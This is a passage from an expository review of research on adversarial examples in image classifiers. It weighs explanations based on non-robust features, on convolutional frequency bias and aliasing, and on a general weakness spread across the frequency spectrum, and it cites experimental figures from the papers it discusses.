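The view also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label set, and the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

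### Adversarial examples that are plain errors

The experiment shows that some perturbations contain useful patterns, but others may not. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations designed to contain none. The method attacks one CIFAR-10 network *f* while ten similar networks *f*ᵢ, trained from different random starting weights, act as a check. With *t* for the target class, the attacker minimises

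*L*(*f*, *x*, *t*) + average over *i* of *L*(*f*ᵢ, *x*, *y*).

The first term pushes the attacked network, *f*, towards the target class, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class. A pattern typical of the target class would mislead all eleven, so the attack has to exploit something specific to *f*.

With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, this attack succeeded on 98.6% of pictures, about as often as PGD. But only 0.8% of its examples made a newly trained network choose the target class, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with these perturbations. The new network gave the correct label for 2.5% of ordinary test pictures and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned only from what people can see.

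Nakkiran's repetition of the experiment with ordinary PGD also weakens the original result somewhat. Under the L-infinity budget, the new network gave the correct label for 23.7% of test pictures and the shifted label for 40.4%. It had clearly learned something from the hidden patterns, but it had learned more from the visible animals. With an L2 budget of 2.5, five times the original, it gave the correct label for 33.2% and the shifted label for 27.3%. The strong preference for hidden patterns that Ilyas and colleagues reported therefore depends on how the perturbations are made.

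An artificial example shows that errors of this kind can arise without any fragile pattern in the data. Nakkiran made pictures that were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear rule separates the black pictures from the white ones even under perturbations of 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted nearly all 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, and a perturbation of 0.01 then changed its output on almost every test picture. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels.

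Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* that such errors exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that useful non-robust features are at least partly responsible for adversarial examples, so correcting a network's errors would not be enough to make it robust. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples did not fool other networks and that a new network did not learn from them, as one would expect if shared features explain why attacks transfer.

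That reply preserves the claim but narrows it. An attacker with full access to a network needs only a perturbation that fools that network, even if it fools no other. A network with no non-robust features could therefore remain vulnerable to the kind of errors Nakkiran demonstrated.

### Doubts about the experiment and the definition

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, proposed a different explanation for the result with random labels. The perturbation may add a faint trace of a robust feature, such as a slight green tint in pictures labeled "frog". Because the visible content of those pictures is unrelated to their random labels, the new network can learn from even a weak trace. Goh estimated that such leakage accounts for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy.

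Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had designed the shifted labels partly to guard against it. With shifted labels, the visible content strongly indicates a different label, and a faint trace of a robust feature can't outweigh it. The 43.7% result from the shifted labels is therefore better evidence than the higher 63.3%.

Nakkiran argued that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because for any robust feature one can invent a fragile function that gives the same values on all real pictures and differs only on perturbed ones. By that standard, every dataset contains non-robust features. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, described a related problem, a feature that combines a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that the definition allows this, but answered that a perturbation could reverse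 only the useless part. A network trained on the shifted labels would then learn nothing of value from that feature, whereas their networks did learn. This is a good answer, but it makes the argument that networks use real patterns depend on the experiment rather than on the formal definition.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether the hidden patterns are useful outside the kind of training that revealed them. Ilyas and colleagues had always used supervised learning, in which the network receives a label with every picture. Li and colleagues made one set of pictures containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones, both extracted from supervised networks. They then trained networks on each set by four methods. One method was supervised. The other three used no labels, and learned by matching altered copies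 of a picture, filling in missing patches or removing added noise. The researchers then fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with the accuracy reached when the same method was trained on natural pictures.

On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under every method, while the non-robust features fell to 31% under the worst one. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, supervised training on non-robust features kept 65%, but training by noise removal kept 14%. Adversarial examples made for networks trained by one method rarely fooled networks trained by another. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

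The cause therefore seems to lie partly in the supervised network, which helps determine which of the many faint regularities in a photograph become important. If the patterns were just facts about cats and dogs, any good learning method should find them useful. However, Li and colleagues took their non-robust features from supervised networks, so the comparison favours supervised training, and networks trained without labels might rely on other hidden patterns. Even if a shortcut is useless to every other kind of network, an ordinary supervised classifier can still depend on it and be vulnerable as a result.

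Li and colleagues also tested the images from which non-robust features had supposedly been removed. Networks trained on these images had little robustness to L-infinity attacks from AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. The partial success of Ilyas and colleagues' second experiment may therefore not extend beyond the L2 attacks they used.

### Where the hidden patterns lie in the spectrum

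This evidence does not show that the hidden patterns are high-frequency. Testing that requires removing parts of the spectrum and measuring how much worse a network performs.

Before the debate about features began, Jo and Bengio suspected in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017) that networks score well because training and test photographs share superficial statistics, which a network can use without learning what the objects are. To test this, they removed every frequency above 11 cycles per image from CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide. People could still recognise the objects easily. A 200-layer network trained on ordinary pictures misclassified 5.2% of ordinary test pictures but 23.4% of the filtered ones. A 92-layer network did about as badly, so greater depth hardly helped.

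In the reverse test, a network trained only on filtered pictures misclassified 6.4% of ordinary ones. The frequencies above 11 cycles therefore improved accuracy by little more than one percentage point, yet a network trained with them made over four times as many errors when they were removed. High frequencies may be useful, as the view requires, but on CIFAR-10 a network can do nearly as well without the highest ones.

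Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, connected this dependence to adversarial examples. They split each picture into a low-frequency component, with all frequencies up to a chosen radius *r*, and a high-frequency component with the rest. With *r* = 12, a ResNet-18 classified some CIFAR-10 pictures correctly from the high-frequency component alone, which looks almost blank, but incorrectly from the low-frequency component, which a person can hardly tell from the original. They selected the eight examples they show, so these demonstrate that the effect occurs but not that it is typical.

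Wang and colleagues also tracked what the network learned during training. After one pass through the data, it classified about 40% of the training pictures correctly from frequencies up to 4 cycles per image, and it picked up higher frequencies later. When they shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise, this preference for low frequencies disappeared. They proposed that the network learns low frequencies first because these predict the label more reliably.

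To check this, they trained networks on one component and tested them on whole pictures. Networks trained on frequencies up to 4 cycles reached a test accuracy of 61.7%. Those trained on frequencies above 4 cycles reached 20.0%, and those trained on frequencies above 8 or 12 did no better than guessing. These results show that the high component is a poor basis for classifying ordinary photographs. They don't contradict Yin and colleagues, who removed the low frequencies from both the training and test pictures, because a network that has never received low frequencies may fail when they appear.

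If reliance on high frequencies causes the vulnerability, weakening a network's response to them should help. Wang and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother first-layer filters, in which neighbouring weights are similar. They then smoothed the filters of finished networks directly, by adding to each weight a fraction ρ of its eight neighbours:

*w*ᵢⱼ → *w*ᵢⱼ + ρ · (sum of the neighbouring weights).

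For a large filter, this would be much like blurring the picture first. The match is looser here because the filters are 3 by 3, so all but one of the weights lie on the border, where the method has to supply values for the missing neighbours.

The table shows how smoothing affected accuracy. The budgets are L-infinity limits for pixel values between 0 and 1, so 0.03 is about 8 grey levels and 0.09 is about 23.

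| Network | Unperturbed | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, smoothed (ρ = 1) | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed (ρ = 1) | 63.8% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

Smoothing lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on unperturbed pictures by 22 points and left its accuracy under attack below the 10% expected from guessing. The smoothed ordinary network outperformed the adversarially trained one at the larger budget, but only because both had almost completely failed. At the smaller budget, smoothing made the adversarially trained network worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that smooth filters don't always make a network robust, although robust networks tend to have them. Later defences filter the picture or the network's internal maps in more elaborate ways.

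### High frequencies or middle ones?

Splitting the spectrum at a fixed radius can give misleading results, because photographs have so much of their energy at low frequencies that removing the low half destroys far more of the image than removing the high half. *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Abello, Hirata and Wang, 2021) instead divided the spectrum into bands of equal energy, five for small images and ten for larger ones. It removed one band at a time from the test images and measured the loss of accuracy in three families of CNN on four image datasets.

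On CIFAR-10 and on small photographs of house numbers, some higher frequency bands affected accuracy more than the lowest one. On larger pictures of animals and faces, the lower bands generally had more effect. The results varied far more between datasets than between network designs, which suggests the cause is in the data. However, all three network families were convolutional, so the comparison can't rule out a tendency that all CNNs share.

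Abello and colleagues then divided each loss of accuracy by the mean squared change in the pixels. This ratio is closer to what matters to an attacker, which is how much damage a small change can do. It was highest in the middle and upper bands for every collection, and they suggested that "mid-frequency" would describe the bias better than "high-frequency". They thought a high-frequency bias was unlikely to explain all of the networks' fragility. Removing a band is a much cruder change than a perturbation computed from the gradient, so these ratios show where networks are sensitive but do not measure robust accuracy.

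### Frequency shortcuts and the shape-based classifier

Later work looked for the frequencies that a network uses to recognise a given class. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, first made artificial pictures in which one class had energy in only a single frequency band. Networks learned that class first whether the band was the lowest or the highest. Networks trained on photographs therefore learn low frequencies first because of what photographs are like, not because networks always start there.

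They then trained networks on ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time, measured how much the loss rose, and kept only the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised it most. A network has learned a frequency shortcut if it can recognise the class from these frequencies alone and also gives that label to pictures of other things filtered in the same way. An ordinary ResNet-18 had learned such a shortcut for zebras. From 5% of the frequencies, it recognised 80% of the zebras but also classified 12% of the other pictures as zebras. The shortcut was evidently based on the stripes, since the network also labelled a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra.

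Training that favoured shape changed the shortcut a ResNet-18 used but did not stop it from using one. The network was trained with the repainted pictures that Geirhos and colleagues had designed to make texture useless. It lost its shortcut for zebras but acquired a new one for Siamese cats, which Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues classed as shape-based. Given only 5% of the frequencies, it recognised 98% of the Siamese cats but also labelled 55% of all the other pictures as Siamese cats.

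Newer networks also learn frequency shortcuts. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) found them in both CNNs and transformers trained on all of ImageNet. Most of these shortcuts matched textures. They helped the networks classify unfamiliar test images that kept the original textures, but hurt performance on drawings and other renditions that did not.

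A frequency shortcut isn't necessarily a non-robust feature. Zebra stripes have strong contrast, and an attacker might need a large perturbation to reverse them. The two studies of shortcuts show that networks rely on narrow evidence, but they don't show that this evidence is easy to fake, because neither measured how small a perturbation would be enough.

If this view is right, a high shape bias does not by itself protect a classifier. A pattern is non-robust if a small change can easily reverse it, and this can be true of patterns in shape as well as texture. Repainting the training pictures removes hidden patterns in the texture but leaves any that lie along the contours, such as the exact way brightness changes across the edge of an ear. If these predict the label, ordinary training will use them. The adversarial perturbation should then shift towards the contours, and it should often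 fool other networks trained on similar pictures.

On this view, a shape-based network will be more robust only if training also makes relying on fragile patterns useless or harmful, as adversarial training does. The network will then probably lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures. If a shape-based network resisted small perturbations even though its training pictures contained useful fragile patterns and nothing in its training discouraged their use, that would be evidence against the view.

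## The view that convolution itself favours high frequencies

Some kinds of network rely on fine patterns much more than others, even when trained on the same photographs. This suggests that part of the cause is the architecture. On this view, a CNN's small, repeated filters and coarse sampling make it sensitive to high frequencies, and adversarial perturbations exploit that sensitivity.

### Which solution training prefers

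Most networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training images, so many different settings of the weights would label every one correctly. Implicit bias is the tendency of training to reach some of these settings rather than others.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studied this tendency in networks without ReLU or pooling, which compute a weighted sum of the pixels. It compared fully connected networks, in which every unit has its own weight for every input, with convolutional networks whose filters are as wide as the picture. Both can produce any weighted sum, so they differ only in how their weights combine to produce it.

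Let β be the final weights on the pixels and β̂ their Fourier transform, which gives the network's gain at each frequency. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, if training succeeds and settles down, a fully connected network of any depth ends with the smallest sum of squared weights that separates the classes by a given margin. A convolutional network with two layers instead ends with the smallest value of

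|β̂₁| + |β̂₂| + … + |β̂ₙ|.

The difference arises because the total gain *g* at a frequency in the two-layer convolutional network is the product of two gains, *a* and *b*. Training of this kind tends towards a small sum of squared weights across all layers, and the way to obtain *g* with the smallest sum is to make *a* and *b* equal, which gives *a*² + *b*² = 2*g*. The sum therefore grows in proportion to the gain rather than to its square.

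Suppose that waves at two frequencies help to tell cats from dogs, one with a strength of 1 and the other with a strength of 0.8, and that the score has to reach 1. The fully connected network uses both, with gains of 0.61 and 0.49. The convolutional network's solution is sparse in frequency, with a gain of 1 for the stronger wave and 0 for the other. With *L* layers, the penalty at each frequency is proportional to the gain *g* raised to the power 2/*L*, so the bias towards few frequencies grows with depth. The penalty for using both waves, with the gains above, is 10% higher than for using only the stronger one when there are two layers, and 48% higher when there are four.

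Architecture can therefore affect robustness even in linear networks, as *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) points out. But the theorem doesn't explain why the selected frequencies should be high. It also assumes filters as wide as the input, and Gunasekar and colleagues noted that narrower filters could change the bias.

### Why small filters let high frequencies through

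Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) proposed the missing step in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*. They later published a revised version with more experiments, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024). Their argument uses the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, under which a pattern that occupies only a few pixels must contain a wide range of frequencies.

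A small filter is a poor low-pass filter, whatever its weights. In a row of 32 pixels, for example, the highest frequency is 16 cycles per row. A filter with a single non-zero weight has the same gain at every frequency, so 72% of its energy (the sum of its squared gains) lies above 4 cycles. Averaging three neighbouring pixels reduces this share to 29%, and no choice of three weights can bring it below 28%. An average of 15 pixels has only 5% of its energy above 4 cycles, and a smoother filter of the same width can have less than 1%.

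This sets a minimum for a single filter, but it doesn't show that training will prefer high frequencies. The argument is even weaker for several layers, because the proof assumes that the low-frequency share of a stack of filters can't exceed the product of the individual shares, which is not true in general. For example, two three-pixel averages in a row act as one five-pixel filter with 12% of its energy above 4 cycles, less than half the share for one average. A deep network of small filters could suppress high frequencies if training led it to, and only experiments can show whether it does.

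### Comparing architectures on the same pictures

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks with full-width filters and convolutional networks with small, local filters. They also trained locally connected networks, which have small filters but learn different weights at each position. Each kind had one or three hidden layers, with or without ReLU.

The results for full-width filters matched the theorem. In linear networks with three hidden layers, the sum of the absolute gains was 1,418 for full-width convolution, 2,168 for the fully connected network and 2,392 for local convolution. Ordinary small filters therefore don't seem to produce the sparsity the theorem predicts, so the argument about them depends on which frequencies they favour.

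Caro and colleagues compared these frequencies by measuring the half-power frequency, below which half of a pattern's energy lies. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers, the weights and adversarial perturbations both had higher half-power frequencies for networks with local convolution than for those with full-width convolution or for locally connected networks. Locally connected networks also have small filters, so small filters are not enough to produce the effect unless the network also uses the same filter everywhere. When the researchers varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels, smaller filters led to more high-frequency energy in the weights, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

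Another experiment tested which patterns each network could detect. The team added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 picture, the same for all pictures of a class, and restricted it to low, middle or high frequencies. The high-frequency pattern was a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one because photographs have less contrast at high frequencies. The test pictures contained the same patterns, so a network that detected them could classify almost perfectly. Without the patterns, linear networks were only about 35% to 41% accurate.

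All the networks learned the low-frequency pattern and reached at least 99.8% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of the linear networks with the other two patterns.

| Network | Hidden layers | Middle-frequency pattern | High-frequency pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Fully connected | 3 | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Full-width convolution | 1 | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Full-width convolution | 3 | 39.8% | 41.0% |
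| Locally connected | 1 | 44.4% | 46.2% |
| Locally connected | 3 | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Local convolution | 1 | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Local convolution | 3 | 94.2% | 98.5% |

This is the best evidence for the view, because every network received the same useful pattern and only the deeper local convolutional network learned to use it well. Photographs may contain many hidden patterns that predict the label, and the architecture influences which of them a network learns.

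Local convolution evidently makes fine patterns easier to learn, but a network comes to depend on them only if they are useful in its training pictures. On handwritten digits, which have little useful fine detail, Ortega Caro and colleagues found no clear difference between the architectures' perturbations.

### Perturbations for transformers

Vision transformers divide a picture into square patches and combine information from all of them using a mechanism called attention, with almost no convolution. If local convolution causes the high-frequency bias, adversarial perturbations for vision transformers should be coarser than those for convolutional networks.

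The team trained transformers with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, reaching about 80% accuracy. They compared these with a ResNet-18 whose training they had stopped at a similar accuracy. All the transformers' perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies than the ResNet's, and larger patches moved the energy lower still. A transformer's first layer applies the same weights to every patch, which makes it a kind of convolution. When the team gave each patch its own weights instead, the energy moved to even lower frequencies.

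Caro and colleagues found the same order among off-the-shelf ImageNet models. Perturbations for CNNs had the highest half-power frequencies, those for transformers had the lowest, and those for hybrids of the two fell in between. These models differed in more than their use of convolution, so the controlled CIFAR-10 experiments are better evidence of the cause.

All the networks in these comparisons predate 2025. In 2026, Shao and colleagues reported a rise towards high frequencies that fits the view, but they tested only CNNs. Part of that rise comes from geometry that is the same for every architecture and so can't explain why transformers and CNNs differ.

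### Sensitivity to single waves

A convolution handles each wave separately, so in a stack of linear convolutional layers the most damaging perturbation of a given L2 size can be a single wave. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), Tsuzuku and Sato proved this for layers that don't shrink the image, then tested whether real CNNs have the same weakness.

Tsuzuku and Sato's attack adds the same wave to every picture. The attacker needs no gradient and can choose the wave by testing which frequency changes the most predictions. On ImageNet, they used one wave against four CNNs. With a limit of 10 grey levels, it changed 35% to 50% of the networks' predictions, while random noise within the same limit changed 8% to 12%. Universal perturbations, which other researchers had optimised to work on many pictures, changed 46% to 65%. On CIFAR-10, where they chose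 a frequency for each network, a single wave changed 51% to 82% of predictions.

Fully connected networks had no such weak frequencies on most of the datasets, which again suggests that convolution causes them. But the weak frequencies were not always high. The ImageNet networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones, and Tsuzuku and Sato called it a myth that adversarial perturbations tend to be high-frequency. Yin and colleagues also found that waves can fool CNNs, but the ordinary ImageNet networks they tested were highly sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies.

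In *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023) compared the frequencies a network needs with those an attack needs. For each picture they learned two masks that assigned every frequency a number between 0 and 1, using a penalty that pushed most of these numbers towards zero. One mask kept the frequencies the network needed to classify the original picture correctly, and the other kept those that made it misclassify the attacked version.

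For PGD, the average cosine similarity between the two masks was 0.49 for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. On ten ImageNet classes, it was 0.60 for a ResNet-18 and 0.53 for a vision transformer. Cosine similarity is 1 for masks with the same pattern and 0 for masks with no frequencies in common. A more flexible measure of correlation gave 0.60, 0.62 and 0.58 for the same three models, and a test that shuffled the pairs suggested that the match was unlikely to be chance.

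So attacks seem to target many of the frequencies that a network already relies on. But this is weak evidence that convolution is responsible, because the match was nearly as strong for the transformer. Some overlap is also expected because the attacked picture is almost the same as the original.

### How sampling turns a fine pattern into a broad one

Aliasing is another way a CNN's design could make it vulnerable. Many CNNs shrink their feature maps with a stride of 2, so a layer computes its result only at every second position. Take a row of eight pixels and two waves, each with an amplitude of 4 grey levels.

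| Wave | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, 3 cycles per row | +4 | −2.8 | 0 | +2.8 | −4 | +2.8 | 0 | −2.8 |
| Broad, 1 cycle per row | +4 | +2.8 | 0 | −2.8 | −4 | −2.8 | 0 | +2.8 |

If a layer keeps only pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7, both waves become +4, 0, −4, 0, so later layers receive the same input for both. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the same subsampling would turn a pattern of 95 cycles per image into one of 17 cycles, about the frequency of the stripes on the tabby cat's flank. Fine grain can therefore directly disturb a classifier that relies on coarse shape through aliasing.

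The layer's filter acts before the sampling, so it could remove the fine wave. To prevent aliasing completely, it would have to block the upper half of the spectrum and keep the lower half, and a three-pixel filter can't separate the two that sharply.

*Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs* (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2022) compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. It measures aliasing as the difference between a network's feature map after sampling and a version without the frequencies that would fold over. At four sampling steps in one network design, the correlation between aliasing and robust accuracy ranged from −0.77 to −0.97, so networks with less aliasing were generally more robust.

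In a second design, an ordinary network had an aliasing score of 12.1 and a robust accuracy of zero under PGD, while adversarial training with PGD gave a score of 6.3 and a robust accuracy of 56.4%. But the network with the lowest aliasing score, 4.0, had a robust accuracy of only 46.7%. Aliasing and robust accuracy also changed together during training. Aliasing rose sharply when some networks trained on FGSM examples suddenly lost all their accuracy under PGD.

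These are only correlations, and adversarial training may reduce aliasing simply by weakening the response to high frequencies. The score also depends on activation strength, so weaker feature maps can appear to have less aliasing. Experiments that change the layers are more informative. In *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) reduced aliasing in a ResNet-50. This raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD from 12% to 62% at a budget of 2 grey levels, but only from 0% to 6% at 8 grey levels.

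*How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021) found that aliasing affected about half of the frequency components in a network's intermediate layers, and that PGD attacks increased this share only slightly. This suggests that aliasing is not the main weakness that attacks exploit, although an attack could put more energy into already aliased components without changing their number.

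### Attacks still work without convolution

Ortega Caro and colleagues found that networks without convolution were not much harder to attack than a convolutional one. PGD with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on every picture for the ResNet-18 and the fully connected networks, and on 99.7% to 100% of pictures for the six transformers. Removing convolution changed what the perturbations looked like, but it should also have made the networks much harder to attack if convolution were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability.

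This test can't show whether transformers are slightly more robust, because the attack was strong enough to fool every network. In Basile and colleagues' experiments, PGD fooled a ResNet-20 on 69% of pictures with a budget of one grey level and on 99.8% with three. Architectures might differ in robustness at such small budgets, but only by degree.

The architecture also does not fully determine the frequencies of the perturbations. When Grabinski and colleagues attacked adversarially trained CNNs, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, although these networks had the same filters and strides as ordinary ones. In one network that suddenly lost its robustness during training, the perturbations moved to higher frequencies within a few passes through the data, a shift that must have come from the weights because the architecture had not changed.

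Architecture is therefore a better explanation of why perturbations for ordinary CNNs are often fine-grained than of why adversarial examples exist. Training a CNN on repainted or blurred pictures changes what it learns about shape, but its filters stay small and its strides stay the same, so it may still be vulnerable to high-frequency attacks. A transformer with the same shape bias should be less sensitive to the finest patterns, but an attacker could use coarser ones instead.

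## The view that the weakness is general and its frequency incidental

Removing convolution from a network makes its adversarial perturbations coarser but hardly makes the network harder to attack. This is expected on the third view, which holds that an attacker can find a small but damaging change in almost any part of the frequency spectrum because a classifier adds up evidence from many thousands of pixel values. The training images, the architecture and the method of attack affect which frequencies the perturbation uses. Some adversarial examples are high-frequency, but on this view their frequency does not explain why they work.

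Supporters of this view can also explain why so many perturbations look fine-grained. An image has far more high-frequency components than low-frequency ones, so even a perturbation with its energy spread evenly across all of them would look like fine static. The high frequencies need a separate explanation only if they hold more of the energy than an even spread would give them.

### The spectrum changes with the pictures

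In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. They attacked each network using PGD, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other two. They then used the discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into cosine waves, to compute how strongly the network's highest class score responded to the perturbation at each frequency.

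The response was strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but at low to middle frequencies on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. This difference remained when the researchers used a VGG-16 network, switched to L2 attacks or shrank the larger images before training, so neither network design nor image size seems to account for it.

A second experiment measured which frequencies the networks depend on. Maiya and colleagues divided the spectrum into four bands and deleted a random share of one band from the training pictures. Deleting 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, about 10% on Tiny-ImageNet and about 35% on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest band made little or no difference on Tiny-ImageNet or ImageNet. So the networks trained on larger pictures depended more on coarse detail, and coarse perturbations affected them more.

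The dataset also affected which perturbations were worth training against. When the team gave low-frequency perturbations more weight in adversarial training, robust accuracy rose on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell. On ImageNet, this fall was steep only when low frequencies had 90% of the weight. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose at first and then fell steeply, because the training neglected the high frequencies that matter most there.

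Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, tried the same remedy on three kinds of picture. They used photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-10 and a small ImageNet collection with ten broad classes. They trained each network to minimise

*L* + λ₁‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*_low)‖² + λ₂‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*_high)‖²,

where *L* is the usual loss, *f* gives the class scores, and *x*_low and *x*_high are the picture after a low-pass and a high-pass filter. The first penalty makes the network give similar scores when the fine detail is missing. The second does the same for missing coarse detail. The table shows the best robust accuracy that any filter setting achieved under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.03, or about 8 grey levels.

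| Training pictures | Low-frequency penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Small ImageNet | 0% | 36% |

The low-frequency penalty helped only on photographs of house numbers. Most of the useful information in those photographs is coarse, and an ordinary network trained on them was already insensitive to the highest frequencies. On CIFAR-10, where useful information covers the whole spectrum, the penalty gave no protection. Even with the high frequencies also removed from the CIFAR-10 pictures, robust accuracy reached only 11%.

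This is good evidence that no single frequency-based remedy works for every dataset. It is weaker evidence that high frequencies are harmless, because the penalty compares only a photograph with its blurred version. A network can give both the same score and still respond strongly to a fine pattern that never occurs in photographs.

### Attacks confined to part of the spectrum

If a network's weakness were specific to high frequencies, an attack limited to low ones should fail. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this on the four best defences from a 2017 competition. Each defence processed the picture before passing it to a group of classifiers. One used a trained denoiser, one resized and padded the picture at random, one shifted and rotated it, and one smoothed it. The team put each processing step in front of the same adversarially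 trained ImageNet network.

The attacks on 1,000 pictures used a version of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next. The maximum perturbation size was 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones. Some attacks could use only the lowest 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction, or 18.3% of all components. Others used the same number of high-frequency, mid-frequency or randomly chosen components.

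The low-frequency attack always did better than the other restricted attacks, so a smaller search space can't explain its success. It also beat the unrestricted attack by a wide margin when the attacker computed the perturbation on the adversarially trained network alone and applied it to the defended versions. The winning defence, the denoiser, gave no extra protection against it. The defended networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as an undefended one.

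However, the low-frequency restriction weakened the attack against the undefended network. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defences had removed much of the vulnerability to higher frequencies but left the vulnerability to low ones. The perturbations were visible at 16/255, although people could still recognise the pictures. The experiment therefore shows that low-frequency attacks can defeat defences, but not that they are as hard to notice as fine-grained ones.

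The advantage also disappeared on small pictures. With a budget of 8/255, attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network succeeded 54.6% of the time using all 32 by 32 frequency components, 46.4% using the lowest 16 by 16, and 26.5% using the lowest 4 by 4. The network misclassified 12.9% of pictures without any attack, which probably accounts for part of each figure.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, divided the spectrum more finely. They attacked an ordinary ImageNet CNN with PGD, keeping only one frequency band of the gradient at each step. The network was 73.2% accurate on unperturbed images. In the table, frequencies above 112 cycles per image belong to diagonal waves.

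| Band of the attack (cycles per image) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 50.6% |
| 0 to 15 | 17.5% |
| 15 to 30 | 4.8% |
| 45 to 60 | 5.1% |
| 75 to 90 | 3.0% |
| 105 to 120 | 6.8% |
| Above 125 | 23.3% |

Perturbations confined to any band 15 cycles wide between 15 and 120 made the network fail on more than nine pictures in ten. The lowest band, from 0 to 15, was less effective, but it also has far fewer waves for the attacker to combine. The number of waves in a band grows with the area of the ring it covers, so the band from 75 to 90 has about eleven times as many as the lowest band. The band from 75 to 90 also has nearly four times as many waves as the band from 15 to 30, yet it was only slightly more damaging.

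These bands are not completely separate, because PGD with an L-infinity budget keeps only the sign of the gradient. This step turns a smooth wave into a square one. For example, a wave of 10 cycles per image gains weaker components at 30, 50 and 70 cycles, which together contain about 14% of the energy. Zhang and colleagues also built a version of the attack that skips this step and so keeps the perturbation inside its band. It could still fool networks, but its low-frequency perturbations were easier to see.

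They then trained new networks on pictures that contained only one frequency band. A network trained on frequencies up to 15 cycles was 58.6% accurate on such pictures, and an attack in the same band reduced this to 0.3%. The ordinary network was still 17.5% accurate under an attack in that band, so the network that had to rely on coarse detail was easier to fool with coarse perturbations.

The same network had an accuracy of 0.0% when the attack used only frequencies above 15 cycles, which were missing from its training pictures. It can't have learned useful patterns at those frequencies, so the view that networks use real hidden patterns doesn't explain this failure. The small filters of a CNN might explain it, since they let high frequencies through even if training doesn't use them. The result also makes the 0.3% figure weaker evidence, because a little energy leaking out of the low band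 could cause many of the errors.

Recent models can also be vulnerable to both low- and high-frequency perturbations. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) describes PGD attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. On 400 examples with a budget of 8/255, the attacks succeeded 79% of the time with low-frequency perturbations and 82% with high-frequency ones. Both kinds may succeed with such a large budget even if one needs a much smaller perturbation than the other.

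### Adding the fine detail back

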